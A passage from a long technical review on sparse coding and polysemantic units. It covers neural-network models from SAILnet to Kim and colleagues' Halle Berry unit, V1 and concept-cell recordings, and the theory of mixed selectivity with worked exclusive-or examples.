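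The local rule for dᵢ only approximates the true gradient. Dodds derives a condition for the approximation to be safe: the share of images that activate a given unit should be far below √(2π/N), where N is the number of units. This limit is 0.064 for 1,536 units and would be 0.0025 for a million, so larger networks would need much sparser activity. Zylberberg and colleagues trained a network of 1,536 units with p = 0.05, which is not far below the limit. The network still learned the usual features, so the condition is probably too strict.

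A fixed target rate can make units harder to interpret in a way that neither LCA nor a plain sparsity penalty does. Suppose a cause appears in one image out of a thousand. A unit devoted to it would need to spike 50 times at each appearance to average 0.05 spikes per image. If it spikes less than that, its threshold falls until other images activate it too. The inhibition rule creates a similar problem for causes that tend to occur together. Units that tracked them faithfully would be correlated, and the rule increases the inhibition between them until they are not. SAILnet can also waste units. Its rules do not directly compare what two units have learned, and Dodds found that groups of units sometimes learn the same feature and then suppress one another almost completely.

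### What a second layer adds

None of these circuits goes beyond one layer, and one layer of sparse coding yields units for edges. The obvious way to get units for objects is to learn a second sparse code from the first layer's activity. Kim, Hannan and Kenyon (2017) explain in *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* that a sparse code is a difficult input for further sparse coding, so most stacked models first make it denser.

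In *predictive coding*, one framework for connecting the layers, each layer sends the layer below a prediction of its activity, and the layer below sends back the prediction error. According to *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities* (Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues, 2019), Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex was the first to build predictive coding into a hierarchy and to combine it with sparse coding. That model reproduced how stimuli outside a cell's receptive field alter its response.

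Boutin and colleagues' own model, which appeared in a journal in 2021, has two layers. If a is the first layer's activity, c the second layer's, and D₁ and D₂ are the dictionaries, the first layer minimizes

½‖x − D₁a‖² + (k/2)‖a − D₂c‖² + λ₁Σ|aᵢ|

The middle term, the feedback, penalizes first-layer activity that the second layer does not predict, and k sets the strength of this penalty. The second layer minimizes ½‖a − D₂c‖² + λ₂Σ|cᵢ|. All activities are non-negative. The layers have 64 and 128 elements, and the model applies each element at many positions in the image.

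Boutin and colleagues trained one copy on 5,000 varied photographs of animals and vehicles and another on 721 standardized photographs of faces. Both copies had 128 elements in the second layer. They multiplied each element by the first layer's dictionary to get a picture of what it had learned. On faces, the pictures included eyes, noses and mouths. On the varied photographs, they showed only longer edges, which Boutin and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of objects, distances and viewing angles. The face result therefore depends heavily on the photographs being centred and uniform.

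Each second-layer element is also limited to one fixed pattern. Since a ≈ D₂c and x ≈ D₁a, the image x is approximately D₁D₂c, and the product D₁D₂ is itself a dictionary of pictures. The second layer combines edges into larger patterns, but an eye seen from the side still needs a different element from an eye seen from the front.

*Pooling* deals with variation of this kind. A pooling unit takes the activities h₁, h₂, … of a group of lower units and outputs √(h₁² + h₂² + …), so it responds when any of them is active. If the lower units detect an edge at neighbouring positions, the output changes little when the edge moves between them. A pooling unit responds to several patterns by design, and whether it has one meaning depends on whether those patterns are variants of the same thing.

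### Units for faces and cats

Before 2012, stacked models had not learned features much more complex than edges without training data that made the task easier. In 2008 Lee, Ekanadham and Ng trained a sparse deep belief network, a stack of layers that each learn a probability distribution over their input. Le, Ranzato and colleagues say in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011) that it could model certain simple functions of V2, the visual area after the primary visual cortex. A convolutional successor learned a face detector, but from aligned images that all showed faces.

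Le and colleagues suspected that the models and datasets had been too small. They trained a network with a billion adjustable connections for three days on 1,000 machines, using 10 million unlabeled frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network had three stages, each with a layer of filters, a pooling layer, and a layer that normalized local contrast. Each stage minimized the squared reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the summed outputs of its pooling units.

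The sparsity term thus applies to pools rather than to single filters. Two filters in one pool with activities 1 and 0 give that pool an output of 1, and so do two filters at 0.71 each. Within a pool, the penalty therefore lacks the main benefit a sparsity term had in the example of the turned axes, which was to favor one feature per filter. This is not exactly true across the layer because the pools overlap, but the units to examine in this network are the pooled ones.

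Le and colleagues looked for a face unit by presenting 13,026 faces and 23,974 other images. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from the rest. They did the same for human bodies and cat faces. The table gives the percentage of images that the best unit or filter of each kind classified correctly.

| Classifier | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
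| Always answering "no" | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Best unit before training | 67 | 67 | 66 |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74 | 68 | 68 |
| Best first-layer unit | 71 | 67 | 67 |
| Best unit after training | 82 | 77 | 75 |

Some of the gain over guessing comes from picking the best of many units, but the untrained network had the same advantage and reached only 67 per cent. The test images that activated the face unit most were faces, and so was the artificial image that Le and colleagues optimized to activate it. The unit also still responded when a face's size or viewing angle changed. When they trained the network without the images in which a standard detector found a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, about the same as a linear filter's. The face unit evidently depended on faces in the training data, although fewer than 3 per cent of sampled patches contained one.

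The unit is still a mediocre detector. Its accuracy is 81.7 per cent, so it misclassifies almost 6,800 of the 37,000 images, about half as many as always answering "no" would. The experiment is much better evidence that the network represents faces than that any one unit cleanly separates them from other images.

### One person's face and name

Kim and colleagues wanted units that respond to a person however the person appears, like neurons recorded in the human temporal lobe. Their input was a colour photograph of a face, 64 pixels square, and a picture of the person's printed name. The photograph passes through three sparse layers and the name through two, and a joint layer of 512 units receives both. Each layer uses LCA to minimize half the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on absolute activity. Each layer passes up its dense internal states u rather than its thresholded outputs,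 so that the next layer doesn't have to code an already sparse signal. Each layer's reconstruction error also affects the layer below.

The data consisted of 5,763 photographs of 2,189 people. Kim and colleagues had increased the number of pictures of the actress Halle Berry to 370 because they reasoned that a frequent face is more likely to get its own unit. In the joint layer, unit 326 responded strongly to her face alone and to her name alone. Other units responded in the same way to George W. Bush, Colin Powell and Gerhard Schröder.

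A threshold on unit 326 distinguished her face from other images with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. How good that is depends on the mix of test images. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time in an even mix, while always answering "not her" would be right 94 per cent of the time in the full dataset.

Unusually for this period, Kim and colleagues also counted how many units in an entire layer had a given property. In the joint layer, 306 of the 512 units responded to both faces and names, compared with 27 of 512 in an ordinary feed-forward network of the same shape. A unit could respond to the faces and names of fifty people and still be counted, so the count does not show how many units responded to only one person. With 512 units for 2,189 people, at least 1,677 people cannot have had a unit of their own. On average about 20 per cent of the joint layer, or roughly 100 units, was active,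 so Halle Berry's picture presumably activated many units besides unit 326. As Foldiak and Endres note, a highly selective neuron need not be the only one that represents its item.

Kim and colleagues penalised absolute activity in the feed-forward network too, but its joint layer was still about 48 per cent active, and pushing it towards more sparseness badly damaged its reconstructions. So a sparsity term alone did not produce units that joined a face to a name. The competition between units, the feedback between layers, or the feed-forward network's simple addition of its two streams may have made the difference, but the experiment changed all three at once. Training with competition was also slower, at 6.3 seconds per input compared with 0.012 seconds for the feed-forward network.

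### Feedback and the labels of lower units

Feedback makes lower layers harder to interpret. In a small demonstration, Kim and colleagues trained a network on handwritten and printed versions of "B" and "13", then presented a handwritten character that could be either. With the handwriting alone, activity in the handwriting layer was very slightly closer to the typical "B". When they added a printed "13" as a second input, the same handwriting produced activity closer to the typical "13".

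Boutin and colleagues measured the effect on natural images by varying k after training. With feedback, first-layer units that lay along the continuation of an edge became more active, and those beside the edge became less active. The feedback also made the first-layer code of noisy images slightly more similar to that of the clean originals. Such feedback is useful for vision because contours tend to continue. For someone labelling units, "an edge here" becomes something like "an edge here, or weak evidence for one where the next layer predicts it".

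The feedback also made the first layer less sparse. Increasing it from zero to normal strength raised the percentage of active units on both datasets, and strengthening it further raised the percentage again. So in a hierarchy, a layer's sparsity term competes with predictions from the layer above as well as with reconstruction of the input.

### Compressed messages between cortical areas

All of these models assume that a layer receives everything it needs from the layer before it. But real cortical areas often have far fewer fibres between them than they have neurons. According to *compressed sensing*, a mathematical theory from the mid-2000s, a long list of numbers that is nearly all zeros can be recovered from a much shorter list of random mixtures of its entries. *Adaptive compressed sensing* (2009) proposed that the brain gets around the shortage of fibres in this way. Each area would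 unpack its compressed input into a sparse code, compute with that code, and send a compressed version to the next area.

The dictionary from the two-pixel example can illustrate the scheme if its elements now describe wiring. Three units in one area send signals through two fibres, P and Q. Unit 1 drives P, unit 2 drives Q, and unit 3 drives both at 0.71. Both fibres are polysemantic, since P responds to units 1 and 3 and Q to units 2 and 3. When unit 3 alone is active at strength 1, the fibres carry (0.71, 0.71). A receiving area that runs LCA with this dictionary settles with only its own third unit active, at 0.9, and so correctly identifies the sending unit. When units 1 and 2 are active together, which is rare if activity is sparse, the fibres carry (1, 1) and the receiver wrongly settles on its third unit.

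In general, the number of fibres must grow in proportion to the number of active units times the logarithm of the total number of units. If the number of active units stays the same, doubling the total from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore requires only about 10 per cent more fibres.

The receiving area would have no information about how the fibres mix the signals. Isely, Hillar and Sommer (2010), in *Deciphering subsampled data*, showed that it can manage without this information by learning a sparse dictionary for the mixtures themselves. They took image patches of 256 pixels, reduced each to 128 random mixtures, and ran ordinary sparse coding on the mixtures. On artificial images made of eight active waves, 95.4 per cent of the resulting codes had exactly the right eight units active, and removing very small activities raised this to 100 per cent. On natural images the units again came to represent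 localized, oriented edges, and this persisted through three successive stages of compression and unpacking.

This proposal places superposition between areas instead of within them. Units inside an area could each carry one feature while the fibres leaving it carried mixtures, so an experimenter's conclusion about the code would depend on which cells were recorded. Isely and colleagues predict that neurons with long-range connections fire less sparsely than those with only local ones. In a cortex-like model built this way, people would need to label the units inside each area and ignore the channels between areas. They would also have to label each area separately, because the receiving area recovers the sending area's code only up to the order and scale of the units.

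The evidence for the scheme is theoretical. Isely and colleagues call their three-stage model vacuous as a model of computation, because each area only passes on what it received. Their guarantee of recovery holds only for truly sparse input, and natural images are only approximately sparse. More than a decade later, the review *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) still said only that compressed sensing "may" play an important role in the brain.

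### Chosen units and the rest of the layer

Le and colleagues searched a whole network for its best face unit, and Kim and colleagues examined the units that stood out for particular people. Both procedures show that selective units exist, but they give very little evidence of how common such units are. If a layer had 10,000 units, of which 100 carried one feature each and the rest carried mixtures, a search for the best face unit could return the same unit, with the same accuracy, as it would if every unit carried only one feature.

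Even for the chosen unit, a test of faces against random images can easily miss a second meaning. If the face unit also responded to clocks, and clocks made up one in a thousand of the other images, the test would contain about 24 of them. Classifying all of them as faces would lower the accuracy by 0.06 percentage points.

Boutin and colleagues published pictures of all 128 second-layer elements, which avoids selection bias. But they judged the elements by eye and did not count how many had a single describable meaning. The pictures also show dictionary elements, not receptive fields.

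Testing whether most upper units carry one feature would require drawing units at random, collecting inputs from the whole range of each unit's activity rather than only those that activate it most, writing a description, and checking it on new inputs. None of these experiments did this. Good results for faces would also not show that the same holds for other features. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues later argued in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that a unit in a sparse autoencoder specializes in a concept only if the concept's arrangement in the data fits the assumptions built into the autoencoder, and concepts differ in how they are arranged.

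No one tested whether the share of readable units rises or falls with network size, either. Le and colleagues came closest by varying the number of filter sets in the network. Accuracy on faces changed only slightly, but this was again the accuracy of the single best unit.

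## What recordings from visual cortex and the temporal lobe show, 2000 to 2026

Since about 2000, neuroscientists have tested sparse coding models' predictions about the brain, mainly by recording how neurons in the visual cortex respond to natural images. They can tell fairly easily whether such a neuron is silent most of the time, but it is much harder to tell whether it means one thing. The best-known evidence on that question comes from the human medial temporal lobe, where some neurons seem to respond to a single person.

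### Two measures of sparseness

Suppose a researcher puts the responses in a table, with a row for each neuron and a column for each image. *Lifetime sparseness* describes a row, or how selectively one neuron responds over many images. *Population sparseness* describes a column, or how few neurons produce most of the response to one image. The same formula works for both. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, write it as

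S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

For lifetime sparseness, rᵢ is the neuron's response to image i and n is the number of images. For population sparseness, rᵢ is the response of neuron i and n is the number of neurons. S is 0 if all responses are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, give 0.5 as the value for exponentially distributed firing rates.

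The two kinds of sparseness can differ. If four neurons all fire only for the same one of four images, each has a lifetime sparseness of 1, but the population sparseness for that image is 0.

S is also sensitive to background firing. A neuron that fires one spike for one of ten images, and none for the others, has an S of 1. Adding half a spike to every response lowers S to 0.22, although the neuron still distinguishes the images equally well. Comparing values of S from different laboratories is therefore risky. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, the 2011 paper that introduced SAILnet, states that there is no obvious absolute standard for calling the cortex sparse.

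### Natural images in monkeys and mice

Vinje and Gallant recorded 61 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of two awake macaques. The monkeys watched movies that imitated what falls on a neuron's receptive field as the eyes move around a natural scene. The movies covered either the receptive field alone or the receptive field and some of its surroundings.

| Movie diameter, in receptive fields | Average lifetime sparseness | Kurtosis of pooled responses |
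|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 10.2 |

The surroundings made the neurons more selective, mostly by suppressing them. Where the surroundings significantly changed a response, they reduced it about 4.5 times as often as they increased it. Responses of different neurons also became less alike. One would expect both effects if neurons compete to represent an image, as units in the locally competitive algorithm do.

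Some of the sparseness comes from timing. Neurons often fire a burst just after the eyes move and then fire less, and averaging over each fixation lowers the sparseness from 62 to 45 per cent. The results of a control experiment are harder to reconcile with the theory. A code adapted to natural scenes should be especially sparse for those scenes, but in 22 neurons the sparseness was about the same for sequences of striped gratings. Vinje and Gallant suggest that oriented patterns, which both kinds of movie contain, may be enough to produce the sparseness.

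In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured population sparseness directly, instead of estimating it by pooling neurons mostly recorded at different times. They used a microscope that detects the calcium entering active cells, and showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques while imaging 1,225 neurons in one and 982 in the other. On average, 6.0 neurons in the first monkey and 4.1 in the second responded to an image at more than half their own peak, which is under 0.5 per cent of the neurons imaged in each.

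The average neuron also responded this strongly to under 0.5 per cent of the images. With this measure, average population sparseness and average lifetime sparseness have to agree, because both count the same strong responses, once by image and once by neuron. Tang and colleagues nonetheless present the agreement as a finding.

The half-peak threshold also depends on the number of images, because showing a neuron more images tends to produce a higher peak response. If a neuron's responses were exponentially distributed, about 7 per cent of them would exceed half the peak in a test of 100 images, and about 1.6 per cent in a test of 2,250. The macaque neurons were sparser than that, but some of the tenfold difference that Tang and colleagues report from earlier estimates could still come from the size of their image set.

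They then tested how much information about the image the strongest responses carry. Using all the neurons, a decoder picked the right image out of 2,250 in 54 per cent of trials for one monkey and 38 per cent for the other. With only the strongest 0.5 per cent of responses, its accuracy was still 28 and 21 per cent, but it took the top 30 to 40 per cent to come close to the accuracy reached with all the neurons. A person who read only the strongly active neurons would therefore miss much of the population's information about the image.

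In 2013, *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* reported evidence for sparse coding in monkeys and cats, no strong evidence in rodents, and debatable evidence in ferrets. For *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* (2020), Yoshida and Ohki imaged 24 patches of V1 in 14 anaesthetized mice, with typically 560 neurons in each patch. About 85 per cent of neurons responded to at least one of the 200 natural images, but only 2.5 per cent responded to any given image. A grating moving in one direction activated 12.5 per cent, so these neurons, unlike the macaque ones, responded more sparsely to natural images than to gratings.

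Population sparseness (S) in the same mice was only 0.36, lower than for an exponential distribution. The recordings therefore look very sparse by a count of responsive neurons but only moderately sparse by S, probably in part because weak activity and noise affect S.

Yoshida and Ohki also described the images with 1,248 small striped patterns and found that a typical neuron's responses depended on about 21 of them. Those patterns lay close together and had similar orientations, so they amount to one describable feature. A neuron's responses can thus depend on several mathematical elements without the neuron having several unrelated meanings.

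### Ferrets, rats and the direction of change

Any population of selective neurons will look sparse, whether or not the cortex optimizes for sparseness. To test whether it does, Berkes, White and Fiser looked at how sparseness changes during learning. They trained a sparse coding model on natural images and confirmed that its activity became sparser. If the cortex learns in the same way, activity in V1 should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience.

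Berkes and colleagues recorded activity in 15 ferrets watching a film, aged from about 30 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days. Two measures of population sparseness and one of lifetime sparseness instead fell with age, and the neurons became more dependent on one another. Each electrode picked up several neurons at once, which makes activity look denser than it is. They reply that this does not affect comparisons between ages, which is reasonable if the electrodes picked up about as many neurons in older animals as in young ones.

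Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, answered with simulations of SAILnet, the spiking network with a target firing rate. Activity became less sparse during training when the units started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and sparser when they started with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Both versions ended with similar sparseness and receptive fields. Olshausen and Field's original program could also lose sparseness if its dictionary elements started very small. A small element needs a large activity to contribute anything, and large activities are heavily penalized, so few units are active at first.

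The ferret recordings therefore do not rule out sparse coding. But if the theory allows sparseness to rise or fall during development, a rise would not have been much evidence for it.

In the second experiment by Berkes and colleagues, which used three adult rats, sparseness rose with the dose of the anaesthetic isoflurane. Their sparse coding model predicted the opposite, because weakening the connections between its units made its activity less sparse, and isoflurane is thought to disrupt signals within the cortex more than the visual input to it. A choice of starting state cannot explain the mismatch, because the rats were adults. The result also makes the figures from Yoshida and Ohki's anaesthetized mice harder to interpret, although they recorded awake mice as well.

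Berkes and colleagues suggest that neurons in awake animals combine the image with predictions from elsewhere in the cortex. Boutin and colleagues' two-layer network behaves this way despite its sparsity terms. Its first layer is sparser without feedback, just as V1 was sparser in the anaesthetized rats.

### Receptive fields that do not fit

Huml, Tasissa and Ba (2023) explain in *Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1* that classical sparse coding learns too many elements with several elongated stripes and too few that look like simple blobs, compared with the receptive fields in Dario Ringach's 2002 measurements in macaques.

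Defenders have found several ways to repair the model. One version limits the number of active units instead of their average activity. SAILnet also produces more varied shapes, and Zylberberg and DeWeese report good quantitative agreement with 250 receptive fields from macaques. Huml and colleagues keep the reconstruction error but change the penalty to

Σ aⱼ‖x − dⱼ‖²

so that activity costs more when a unit's element looks unlike the image patch. This gives more blobs and a more realistic balance of shapes.

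Huml and colleagues also describe a model that learns varied, realistic receptive-field shapes without a reconstruction objective. It is trained so that responses to neighbouring patches vary along few dimensions, while responses to all patches vary along many. Since such different objectives lead to similar receptive fields, a good match with V1 is weak evidence that the brain uses any one of them.

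### The spectrum of population activity

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues analysed how roughly 10,000 neurons in awake mice respond to natural images. When they ranked the principal components of the activity by variance, the variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n. This held even after they removed the similar pattern from the images.

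A 1/n spectrum decays slowly. Over 10,000 components, the first ten would account for 30 per cent of the variance and the first hundred for 53 per cent. The first ten would account for 94 per cent with a 1/n² spectrum, and for 0.1 per cent if the neurons were uncorrelated and had equal variance. The mouse population therefore uses many dimensions, but its neurons are far from independent, whereas the simplest sparse coding models assume independence.

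This is stronger evidence against full independence than against sparseness. Rotating the axes of a code leaves its principal components and their variances unchanged but can make a sparse code dense, as in the example of the two features turned by 45°. A sparse code and a dense one can therefore have the same spectrum, so we can't tell from the slow decay or the high dimension whether single neurons carry single features.

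The exact law is also in dispute. Pospisil and Pillow, in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, find that two exponents fit mouse V1 better than one, and that the later components shrink faster than Stringer and colleagues thought. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1 in macaques too, but based on only 166 neurons.

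Spanne and Jörntell argue in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* (2015) that sparseness weakens generalization. This objection has less force against Graham's claim in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* that sparseness is one goal among several and the brain need not fully optimize it. Graham also points out that spikes use so much energy that only a small fraction of neurons can be active at once. This limit is a good reason to expect few active neurons, but not to expect each neuron to have only one meaning.

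### Neurons with a second feature that silences them

Most of these experiments looked for the images that excite a neuron. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, also looked for the images that suppress it. They recorded 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area, and trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses. The predictions were good enough to use for 443 of the V1 neurons and 205 of the V4 neurons. They then used the networks to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million images, far more than a monkey could view.

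Neurons in both areas ranged continuously from very selective ones to ones that gave graded responses to most images. The less selective neurons tended to have a higher background firing rate, so their firing could fall as well as rise. In many of them, one preferred feature raised firing and a different one lowered it.

Shi and colleagues' unit with an activity of A minus B works in much the same way, and the background rate of these neurons removes the need for negative firing. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that the arrangement may let the cortex represent more features with fewer neurons, which is the usual reason for superposition. But they infer the features from models of the neurons and do not show that these areas are short of neurons. A label based on the images that most activate such a neuron would describe only half of what it responds to.

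### Concept cells

Neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, seem much easier to label. In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues described recordings from patients with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted deep in the brain. *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* recounts that one neuron fired for seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people and places. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another neuron that fired for pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. Researchers call these *concept cells* because they respond to a person or thing however it appears.

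Even the famous examples responded to more than one person. The Winfrey neuron responded weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, but did not fire when Aniston was shown with Brad Pitt. "*Friends*" may therefore be a better label for that neuron than "Jennifer Aniston".

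Related triggers of this kind may be common. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who viewed 100 images from ten categories. A decoder trained on some members of a category could identify others that were not in its training data, which would not have been possible if each neuron responded to a random collection of concepts. The responses therefore depend at least partly on meaning, but this result concerns the whole population and does not rule out unrelated triggers in individual neurons.

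### Why a test of 100 pictures is too small

According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, selective neurons fire for 1 to 3 per cent of the pictures in a test, which may be a single picture in a test of 100. But a person knows many thousands of people, places and things, so the test shows little about whether the neuron would also fire for those not pictured.

In 2006 Waydo and colleagues set out to estimate how many concepts one neuron responds to and how many neurons respond to one concept. An invented example shows the kind of reasoning this requires. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 concepts and researchers show pictures of 100 of them, chosen at random. The table gives the chance of each result for neurons that respond to different numbers of concepts.

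| Concepts that activate the neuron | No picture | Exactly one picture | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 200 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

A neuron that responds to 100 concepts has a 30 per cent chance of responding to exactly one picture in a test of 100, which would make it look perfectly specific. A neuron that responds to only one concept will almost always show no response, because its concept is unlikely to be in the test. The neuron with 100 concepts is therefore about 60 times as likely to respond to exactly one picture. Unless neurons with one concept are far more common than neurons with 100, a neuron that responds to one picture in a hundred probably responds to many other things.

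The same numbers give an estimate of how many neurons respond to each concept. If the average neuron responds to one concept in 200, the average concept activates one neuron in 200, or 50,000 in a region of ten million. The fact that researchers find concept cells at all also suggests that many neurons respond to each concept. If each concept had only one neuron among ten million, researchers who recorded 100 neurons and showed 100 pictures in each patient would expect to find a match in about one patient in a thousand.

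Real tests are not random samples. Pictures of celebrities and landmarks cover only some of what a patient knows, and researchers may choose them because they expect a response. Even so, a neuron that is silent for every other picture in a test could still respond to many other concepts. If the Aniston neuron responded to 3.7 per cent of all other concepts, or about 740 in the example, it would have a one in twenty chance of staying silent for all 80 other pictures. Another neuron fired 45 per cent of its spikes in a session for a picture of Stonehenge, but the session had only 12 pictures. If it was silent for the other 11, it could still respond to almost a quarter of all concepts by the same standard.

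The extreme alternative is a *grandmother cell*, a single neuron that alone represents one concept. Quian Quiroga and his colleagues think a small group of neurons represents each concept. *The Value of Failure in Science* notes that he does not interpret the neurons in his own recordings as grandmother cells.

Larger tests would narrow the range, and so would pictures chosen to challenge a label. Researchers can guess which related concepts to test, such as the rest of the cast of *Friends*, but they have no similar guide to the unrelated concepts that would make a neuron polysemantic.

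### Concept cells during tasks and sleep

A neuron's label also has to hold when the person is not looking at pictures. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports on 1,415 neurons in patients who learned a story about particular concepts. The neurons for those concepts became active together again in deep sleep. They were already tuned to them before the patients learned the story, so their labels did not depend on the new memory.

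*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) fitted decoders to 721 neurons in 24 people during a memory task. A large share of the neurons in each group helped to identify five categories of image. This result is compatible with concept cells, since a neuron that responds only to one dog still helps a decoder to identify animals. But it means that reading only a few selective neurons would miss much of the information about categories.

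The task can change what a concept cell responds to. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 concept neurons in 12 patients who compared pictures. Of these neurons, 33 also fired, after a delay, for a picture of something else, but only when the patient had to compare it with the neuron's own concept. A researcher might therefore have called these neurons polysemantic after a test with the comparison but not after one without it, although "the patient is thinking about this concept" would describe both results.

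## Mixed selectivity and the theories of when neurons mix, 2013 to 2026

A concept neuron that fires for a second picture only during a comparison responds to a combination of the picture and the task. Neuroscientists find such mixed selectivity in many neurons of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. One group of theories explains why a brain would benefit from mixing. Another predicts that neurons will often represent one variable each if their firing rates cannot be negative and they have to save energy. Many cortex-like models have the same two constraints, so they may also develop units that each mean one thing.

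If a neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of two variables, u and v, its mixed selectivity is *linear*. If the rate also depends on their product, the selectivity is *nonlinear*:

rate = b + w₁u + w₂v + w₃uv

*Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* fitted each neuron's rate with and without the product term, and sorted the neurons into pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed. A neuron can be classed as nonlinear mixed without being dedicated to a combination. Suppose it fires once a second when u and v are both absent, twice for u alone, five times for v alone and ten times for both. Adding the separate effects would give six for both, so the fit needs a product term, even though u only doubles the neuron's rate whether or not v is present.

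### Exclusive-or

Suppose an animal sees two cues in turn, each black or white, and must turn right if the colours differ and left if they match. This rule is called *exclusive-or*. Neuron M is on when the remembered cue is white, and neuron V when the visible cue is white, so both are pure. A *linear readout* multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds the results, and turns the animal right if the sum exceeds a threshold θ.

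No choice of weights works. For the animal to turn right when the colours differ, M's weight and V's weight must each exceed θ. When both cues are black, the sum is zero, so θ cannot be negative. When both are white, the sum is the two weights added together, which also exceeds θ, so the animal wrongly turns right.

Adding a neuron C that fires only when both cues are white solves the problem.

| First cue, second cue | M | V | C | M + V − 2C |
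|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| black, white | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| white, black | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| white, white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the readout in the last column gets all four cases right. A neuron that mixed M and V linearly would not have helped, because the readout can already add them.

This is because, if each neuron's activity is a coordinate, M and V place the four cases at the corners of a flat square, and C lifts one corner out of the plane. That raises the *dimensionality* of the code from two to three. There are 16 ways to divide four cases into "left" and "right". A linear readout can make 14 of them from M and V alone, and all 16 with C. The gap widens quickly with more variables. Four on-off variables give 16 cases and 65,536 ways to divide them, and a linear readout from four pure neurons can make only 1,882 of those. Adding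 eleven neurons, one for each pair, triple and quadruple of variables, makes all 65,536 possible.

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues looked for this advantage in the prefrontal activity of monkeys performing a memory task. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, they showed that a population's dimensionality is higher when its neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity than when their selectivity is pure or linearly mixed.

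An animal's errors give some evidence about whether it uses the extra dimensions. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one under an exclusive-or rule. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less exclusive-or information per cell on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The difference was smaller in the primary visual cortex. The mice may have made errors because the neurons that combine the cues failed. Or they may have forgotten the first cue, in which case the neurons would have combined the wrong pair and the measured information would also have fallen.

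Mixing arises so easily that its presence alone is weak evidence that it serves a purpose. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports nonlinear mixed selectivity in 99.9 per cent of 1,000 units in a reservoir model, a type of network whose internal connections are typically random and fixed. The test counted any statistically significant interaction, however small. Hierarchical predictive coding does not prevent mixing. *Frontal cortex function as derived from hierarchical predictive coding* describes a model of that kind in which the activity of six units reliably followed the task. Two responded only to the rule, and the other four responded to combinations of rule, modality and picture.

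Conjunctive neurons may be useful for more than exclusive-or problems. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that conjunctive codes help unreliable neurons transmit information reliably. Areas with mixed neurons can also contain pure ones. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports both in the primate prefrontal cortex, where some neurons responded only to a number, its order or the decision, and others responded to combinations of these.

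### How many variables a conjunction should include

A conjunctive unit can require two variables to have particular values, or three, or all of them. Each added requirement halves the share of inputs that activate the unit, so the number of requirements also determines how sparse the activity is. The table assumes ten on-off variables and one unit for every possible combination of the given size.

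| Values a unit requires | Units | Inputs that activate a unit | Active units still active after one variable changes | After five change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 180 | 25% | 80% | 22% |
| 3 | 960 | 12.5% | 70% | 8% |
| 5 | 8,064 | 3% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

A linear readout from units that each require k values can apply any rule involving up to k variables. But, as in Földiák's comparison of codes, learning carries over between inputs only through the active units they share. The pure units in the first row generalize well, but a linear readout from them cannot compute exclusive-or. The units in the last row form a local code, which supports any rule but does not generalize. Units that combine two or three variables are a reasonable compromise, though how well they work depends on the task.

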